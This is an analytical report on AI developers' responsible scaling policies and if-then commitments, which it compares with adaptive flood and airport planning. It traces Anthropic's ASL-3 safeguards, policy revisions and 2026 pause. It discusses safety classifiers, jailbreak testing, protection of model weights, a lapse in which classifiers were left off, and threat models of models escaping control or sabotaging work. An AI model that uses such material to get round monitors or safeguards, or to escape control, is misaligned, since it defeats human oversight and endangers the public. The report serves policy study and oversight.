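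Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, replied to criticism of this kind. He argued that nuclear engineers assess a limited set of failures in a machine they understand, whereas nobody had yet built an AI model that clearly posed the dangers in question, so there were no incidents to count. Mature methods could take decades to develop, and he thought the realistic alternative to rough commitments was to do very little in the meantime. He therefore wanted companies to make "educated guesses" about thresholds and refine them, much as they release early products and improve them. He suggested that critics ask how often a company revises its policy and whether it resolves the open questions it lists, and he found few public updates so far.

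Campos had already questioned the promise of steady improvement by asking for an example of an industry that had greatly raised its safety ambitions within five years. Aviation took decades to do so and learned from crashes. Karnofsky's comparison with products has a related weakness, because users complain about a bad product soon after its release, while a threshold set too high may produce no complaint until something terrible happens.

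Adaptive planning supports each of them on a different point. Planners who work under deep uncertainty share Karnofsky's doubts about precise forecasts, but they still state their goals. *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) defines success for a Dutch water plan as no floods and a water shortage about once in ten years. Dutch law also sets a flood standard for each protected area, such as a one-in-1,250 chance per year of a critical water level. Choosing such a standard requires a decision about values, which a government or company can make without knowing how fast the sea will rise or AI models will improve. Karnofsky explains why it is hard to measure whether a model meets a standard, but his argument does not show that a policy should go without one.

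### Matching the pieces

Karnofsky wrote that there was little discussion of ideas like if-then commitments before late 2023. That may be true within AI, but nearly every part of an if-then commitment has a counterpart in adaptive planning. The pairings below are this report's interpretation, not Karnofsky's or the planners'.

| Adaptive planning | If-then commitment | Weapons example |
|---|---|---|
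| Plan | Continued scaling | Train and release more capable models |
| Load-bearing assumption | Present safeguards suffice | Novices cannot get decisive help from the model |
| Signpost | Capability evaluation | Question sets and laboratory trials |
| Trigger | Capability threshold less the safety buffer | Results suggesting the model is close |
| Contingent action | Stronger safeguards or delay | Jailbreak-resistant deployment, secure storage, or a pause |
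| Hedging action | Early security work | Hire and build before the trigger |
| Shaping action | Work towards regulation | Develop standards that could bind every developer |

Karnofsky's account matches adaptive planning most closely in its triggers, which are set below the level at which damage occurs. Coastal planners such as Auckland Council do the same. His call for early security work also fits well, because strong protection for model weights takes too long to build if work starts only after an alarm.

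The comparison is weaker for contingent actions. Schiphol's operator would have a runway design ready, but in 2024 nobody knew how to build some of the safeguards that if-then commitments might require, so delay was the only response a developer could be sure of. The comparison is also loose for shaping actions, because regulation could make it easier for a developer to wait but would not make existing safeguards sufficient.

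### Analysis: five differences

The comparison breaks down in five places, which follow from how the two kinds of plan work.

A developer runs the evaluations, interprets them and pays for the response, whereas the Delta Programme gave monitoring to a separate group of experts. For Claude 3, Anthropic said it was hard to define strict pass marks for the misuse tests, so a pass would lead to a discussion with experts about whether the model was really dangerous or the threshold too cautious. This is reasonable when tests are immature, but it lets a company with a product to sell decide whether its own trigger has been reached. Outside audits would reduce this conflict of interest.

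The developer also changes the signal through its own training, whereas planners cannot control the sea level. The sea keeps rising while planners build, but a developer can stop training to hold its own models' capabilities roughly still while it works on safeguards. The reading also depends on how hard the developer tries to draw out a model's abilities.

If the developer continues, the signal may start to change faster. Karnofsky estimated that the top research teams had at most a few hundred people each, and that models able to replace them could be like adding hundreds of thousands more. A buffer based on past progress might then be far too small. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, suggest that policymakers may need to act on interim test results. When harm can spread quickly, waiting often multiplies the damage, while the burden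 of early precautions tends to grow more steadily.

The value of acting also depends on rivals. A dike protects the people behind it whether or not another country builds one. But if two companies have equally dangerous models and only one restricts its own, an attacker can use the other, so the danger from this kind of misuse depends largely on the least protected model. One company's restraint helps more when that company is well ahead of the rest, or when the danger comes from its own model escaping control. Securing model weights helps whatever rivals do, because it stops careless groups from catching up by theft.

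Reaching a threshold in an if-then commitment nearly always brings new restrictions, while a developer that stays below its thresholds can carry on as before. Karnofsky allows an exception for persuasion, where the best response might be to let everyone use the model so that rule-breakers gain no special advantage. Adaptive plans also include capitalizing actions, which take advantage of good news. Without agreed conditions for relaxing safeguards, a developer that finds a safeguard unnecessary has to rewrite its policy, and outsiders may find it hard to tell whether it is correcting a mistake or weakening its commitment.

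Finally, a commitment restricts later choices that adaptive planning tries to preserve. The head of the Delta Programme described the aim as "keeping options open and avoiding 'lock-in'". An airport operator that reconsiders its runway when the trigger arrives is using the plan as intended, but a developer that reconsiders its pause may be breaking a promise. That promise is useful to others only if it is hard to break. Karnofsky wants commitments to be easy to revise, which makes learning easier but weakens the commitments.

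Public planners are also reluctant to bind themselves. For *Designing monitoring arrangements for collaborative learning about adaptation pathways* (2017), Hermans, Haasnoot and colleagues interviewed six people involved in managing the water of the IJsselmeer, a large Dutch lake. Several of the triggers the interviewees named used words such as "frequently" or "often". The only precise figures were ones that politicians had already agreed or that interest groups were using to argue their case. Hermans and colleagues suggest that officials may avoid exact triggers because vague ones leave them more flexibility.

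A commitment that restricts a developer can still preserve choices for everyone else. A developer cannot recall copies of a model's weights once it has published them, so a rule against publishing the weights of models above a threshold leaves society able to decide later how people may use those models.

### The government's part

In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (August 2026), Mengesha, Collins and colleagues directly connect if-then commitments with decision making under deep uncertainty. They write that the commitments "partially escape" reliance on prediction, because a threshold can settle who acts and how without anyone forecasting when they will need to act. But they warn that disagreement about where a threshold lies, or whether a model has crossed it, can block action.

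They argue that the commitments leave out the government's response. A developer's threshold triggers only the developer's own measures. Somebody still has to check the result, compel a company that refuses to act, and deal with an emergency that the safeguards fail to prevent. New laws that require companies to report incidents have the same gap, since they depend on a government being able to do something useful with the report.

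Mengesha and colleagues tested a way of listing what governments would need by rating 13 of 65 possible capabilities, such as containing a deployed model, against a range of crisis scenarios. They judged that governments would have to prepare all but one of the 13 in advance. Some scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system required 12 of the 13 capabilities at once, so a single gap could cause the response to fail. The team made the ratings itself, with at most two per capability, and treats the results as illustrative. Its method does not specify when a government should start investing in any of these capabilities, so governments would still need to set their own triggers.

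## What happened when models neared the thresholds, 2025 and 2026

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards, the first time it had deployed them. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* states that the company had "not yet determined" whether Opus 4 needed the safeguards and might remove them if further tests showed it did not. Anthropic released the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 under ASL-2.

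Uncertainty was enough to trigger the safeguards because Anthropic had changed its policy in October 2024. The 2023 policy relied on specified tests. Under the amended policy, Anthropic had to show that a model was far enough below a threshold or else apply the next set of safeguards. The company had also begun work on the safeguards before any of its models required them, according to its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025).

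### The zone of ambiguity

By February 2026, Anthropic's models passed most of the biology tests that are quick and easy to run, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low. But passing them did not show that the risk was high, and more powerful models were available by the time slower studies ended. Anthropic calls this a "zone of ambiguity". It had hoped that reaching a threshold would instead give it evidence to put before governments and rivals.

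One of those slower studies was a wet-lab trial (one with real laboratory work) that Anthropic supported but did not name. It may be the trial that Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) describe in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic belongs to, helped fund the trial in that paper.

For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone on tasks that model the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet without AI. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers off. The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA, and producing a virus that laboratories use to carry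 genes.

Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40 percent with AI and 19 percent without it. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. When they pooled all the tasks afterwards, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The 95 percent interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have hindered the novices slightly or more than doubled their chances. People with AI did get further on 21 of the 22 steps the team tracked.

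The result is mildly reassuring about the models of mid-2025, but it doesn't settle whether they had crossed a threshold. The novices had an equipped laboratory but only eight weeks, while Karnofsky's imagined attacker had six months. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which suggests that hands-on skill was a large part of the difficulty. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, warn against taking comfort from that difficulty, citing a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make an explosive.

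The trial began a month after Anthropic activated ASL-3, and its results appeared the following February. Planners monitoring sea level can take years to confirm a trend because the sea rises slowly, but the AI models changed faster than anyone could measure them. A trigger that takes effect under uncertainty can still work when the response is manageable, as the ASL-3 safeguards were, but acting under uncertainty is much harder when the response is a long pause.

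### What the trigger produced

The main new safeguard was a set of classifiers, separate AI systems that monitor users' prompts and the model's answers and block a narrow class of help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic also paid outsiders to find jailbreaks and applied more than 100 security controls. One of these controls limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the model weights, which are so large that a thief would need a long time, or a conspicuous amount of bandwidth, to copy them.

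Karnofsky, in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), argues that without something like the RSP, Anthropic would not have made its models as resistant to jailbreaks as they are. Researchers gave the classifiers priority largely because the policy required robustness. The work also needed the staff who run the product, handle customers' exemption requests and deal with partners that host the models. He is unsure whether jailbreak resistance deserved that much effort. He is more doubtful about the security work, and worries that the focus on preventing theft of model weights drew attention from ordinary protections.

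Staff also disagreed about whether ASL-3 security had to stop sophisticated insiders. In May 2025 Anthropic amended the policy to exclude them, reasoning that dangerous users were more likely to reach an unguarded model through a jailbreak than through theft. Two months earlier it had dropped its promise to define tests for the next safety level before building a model at the current one. A May 2025 forum post was titled *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*.

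From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers did not run on Anthropic's platforms for human feedback, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). An internal setting had turned off blocking and logging, and about 50,000 contractors had access to the platforms. Anthropic later searched the transcripts and found no clearly concerning misuse, but it raised its estimate of the risk its models had posed in February 2026 from very low to low. It also said that other gaps in the safeguards were now more likely to exist. Anthropic disclosed the failure itself, and outsiders would have had little chance of finding it.

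### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI reached a similar position in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a system that browses the web and carries out tasks. In the system card, OpenAI said it would treat the model as high capability in biology and chemistry as a precaution, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. In August, Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached the early-warning level for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which lies below the Critical Capability Level. Both companies released their models with safeguards and announced no pause.

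Both companies had also written frameworks under which their commitments could depend on what rivals did. OpenAI's April 2025 revision allowed it to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Google DeepMind said in its February 2025 version that its adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

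The companies' thresholds also use different baselines. OpenAI's 2025 threshold compares a novice's prospects with those of someone using the tools of 2021. Anthropic's 2026 threshold for novel weapons gives the best AI models of 2023 as an example of its baseline. A later baseline makes the same model look less dangerous, because some of the help the model provides was already available by then.

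### Anthropic rewrites its policy

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced its policy with *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026). The old policy had implied that the company would stop if it could not keep risks acceptable, even if no other company did. The new one separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what others do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic will keep the ASL-3 protections regardless, but security strong enough to resist state-backed thieves is now only an industry-wide recommendation.

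Anthropic introduced two new kinds of publication with the change. A Frontier Safety Roadmap sets public goals, and Anthropic grades its own progress on them but does not regard them as hard commitments. It completed one goal, an automated way of finding jailbreaks, in October 2026, ahead of a January 2027 target. Risk Reports, due every three to six months, assess the danger from Anthropic's models, including some that it uses only internally. A report must have outside review if it covers a model past the threshold for automated research and leaves out information that readers need to judge the risk. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has also been able to require an outside review.

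Anthropic invited some review anyway. METR (2026) examined the first report's section on automated research, which rated the risk very low, and found that the section did not adequately support that conclusion. The policy does not require Anthropic to act on such a finding.

The provision about rivals has changed with each major version of the policy, as Williams and Freund describe in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the research organisation GovAI.

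| Version | Effect of rivals' conduct |
|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Anthropic might loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a clearly bad actor scaling so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent |
| 2.0, October 2024 | Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or would soon pass, a threshold without equivalent ones; it would also press the US government to act |
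| 3.0, February 2026 | Anthropic must delay a highly capable model for safety if it has a clear lead, or if all relevant competitors can make strong safety arguments and it does not yet match them |

The first two versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy made strong safeguards the default and let rivals' behaviour excuse the company from them, whereas version 3.0 sets a lower default that rivals' behaviour can raise. The conditions for a compulsory delay are hard to verify because they require clear evidence about models that competitors may be keeping secret. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), effective from July, keeps these conditions and adds that the company would strongly consider pausing in other cases too.

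### The dispute over the dropped pause

Karnofsky led the rewrite and had pushed for it since February 2025, before the first trigger fired. He wanted it partly to remove the temptation to be dishonest about whether a model had crossed a threshold. Declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds would have required Anthropic to pause or slow down alone, so he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models had not. He doesn't think the company made unreasonable calls.

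Karnofsky also thought Anthropic could not put the later safeguards in place in time. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable probability that models would cross the higher thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to protect the weights from state-backed attackers by then without a pause that might last years, or limits on deployment that would have much the same effect. He did not expect rivals to stop as well. He believed some would treat Anthropic's pause as an opportunity, and that a company warning of danger while the evidence remained ambiguous would appear to be raising a false alarm.

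Karnofsky's first argument is an insider's account of the conflict of interest that critics had long suspected. Anthropic could have addressed that conflict without adopting his remedy, by keeping the consequence and giving the judgement to an outside reviewer with no product to sell. He replies that external review is still experimental and that suitable reviewers are hard to find.

The critics' best evidence is the wording of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which calls the RSP "a public commitment" and says that Anthropic will not build or release a model that could cause a catastrophe unless safeguards keep the risks acceptable. Karnofsky answers that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and that the policy contained an escape clause. But that clause was in a footnote, and Anthropic did not invoke it. Version 3.0 describes a careful developer pausing while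 others race ahead, and says that this situation "has not yet arisen". Karnofsky preferred an open revision to a last-minute exception because he thought other companies would learn from an exception that they could drop commitments once they became inconvenient. He accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself.

Williams and Freund began with a negative view of the change and became more positive. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they think it better to admit a constraint than to keep a promise the company would not honour. They value the Risk Reports, especially for covering internal models. But they expect the change to make Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, and they fear that other companies will weaken their policies without adding any transparency. They add that if the problem is that no company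 can act alone, Anthropic should campaign harder for regulation. In June, Anthropic (2026) proposed binding duties for frontier developers, under a government agency with authority to act on test results.

### Reassessment, or removing the response?

In adaptive planning, the failure of basic assumptions is a reason to reassess, and Anthropic can point to several that failed. It had assumed that tests would clearly show when a model crossed a threshold, that crossing one would help persuade governments to act, and that help with the hardest safeguards would arrive in time. On this reading, version 3.0 is a fairly candid reassessment.

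The other reading is that Anthropic removed the contingent action before its trigger could fire. The timing gives this some support. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic said that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold, which meant being able to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher, but that this was becoming harder to rule out and the judgement was more subjective than it liked. Crossing the threshold would have required Anthropic to make a case that it had dealt with the risk of a model pursuing its own goals. Two weeks later version 3.0 dropped that threshold and kept only a much higher one. However, Anthropic had already promised sabotage risk reports for its most capable new models, and these reports cover some of the same issues.

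It has since reworded the higher threshold twice. In version 3.4, one way to cross it is for AI to progress at twice its normal rate, for reasons plausibly connected with automated research. If effective compute normally grows ninefold a year, two years of progress in one would mean 81-fold growth (9 × 9). A model could speed up research a lot without crossing the threshold if other obstacles slowed progress by as much.

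The threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons also changed. In February it covered models able to "significantly help" capable attackers, and since May it has covered models that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. By August, The Next Web reports, Anthropic judged that its models might give such attackers significant uplift but did not meet the new threshold. They may therefore have met the old one. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), thinks the new wording describes a reasonable main scenario but worries that it ignores other routes to a weapon. Under version 3, crossing this threshold would have required Anthropic to extend its existing protections to more uses and send policymakers its recommendations, but not to pause. Anthropic therefore had less to gain from changing the threshold than it would have had a year earlier.

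Reassessment fairly describes why Anthropic changed its policy. But the Schiphol plan specified in advance which measurements would lead the operator to reassess, whereas Anthropic chose when to do so and removed its general promise to delay. The second interpretation fits better for the higher thresholds. The ASL-3 response had already been activated, and it stayed in place.

### What the law adds

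Lawmakers have turned part of this practice into a duty. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the code of practice under the EU's AI Act call for developers to write and publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks. SB 53 also allows fines for large developers that break their own frameworks. The European code asks its signatories to define levels of risk, decide which are acceptable, and hold back if a model exceeds the acceptable levels.

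None of the three sets a common capability threshold or lists the safeguards required once a developer reaches it, so the developer still chooses the trigger and most of the response. Karnofsky wrote in February 2026 that regulators had not come close to requiring specific ambitious safeguards or a pause in stated circumstances. Anthropic meets its legal duties through a separate compliance framework, and its RSP remains voluntary.

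### Restricted releases and a pause

Dangerous capabilities began to limit releases in 2026. Anthropic launched its Fable 5 model with almost all biology queries blocked because harmful requests can look like ordinary research, as it explains in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*. The block let the company offer the model for other work, but it also stopped legitimate biologists' queries. In August, Anthropic disclosed a somewhat stronger internal model that it had no plans to release.

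The pressure increased in November. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic had activated part of its RSP shortly before its stock market listing. Techkoll adds that the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, and its chair, Max Tegmark, criticised the company for racing towards AI that can build itself.

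On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). In the accompanying essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he writes that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required) to hold it back".

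The pause is the delay that the first RSP described, and it came nine months after Anthropic dropped its promise to delay. That counts against the prediction that a company free to continue would always do so. But the pause is voluntary, so Anthropic can end it at any time, and there is no agreed condition for ending it that outsiders could hold the company to. A pause on general release also doesn't restrict how Anthropic uses the models internally, where the risks of sabotage and automated research mainly arise.
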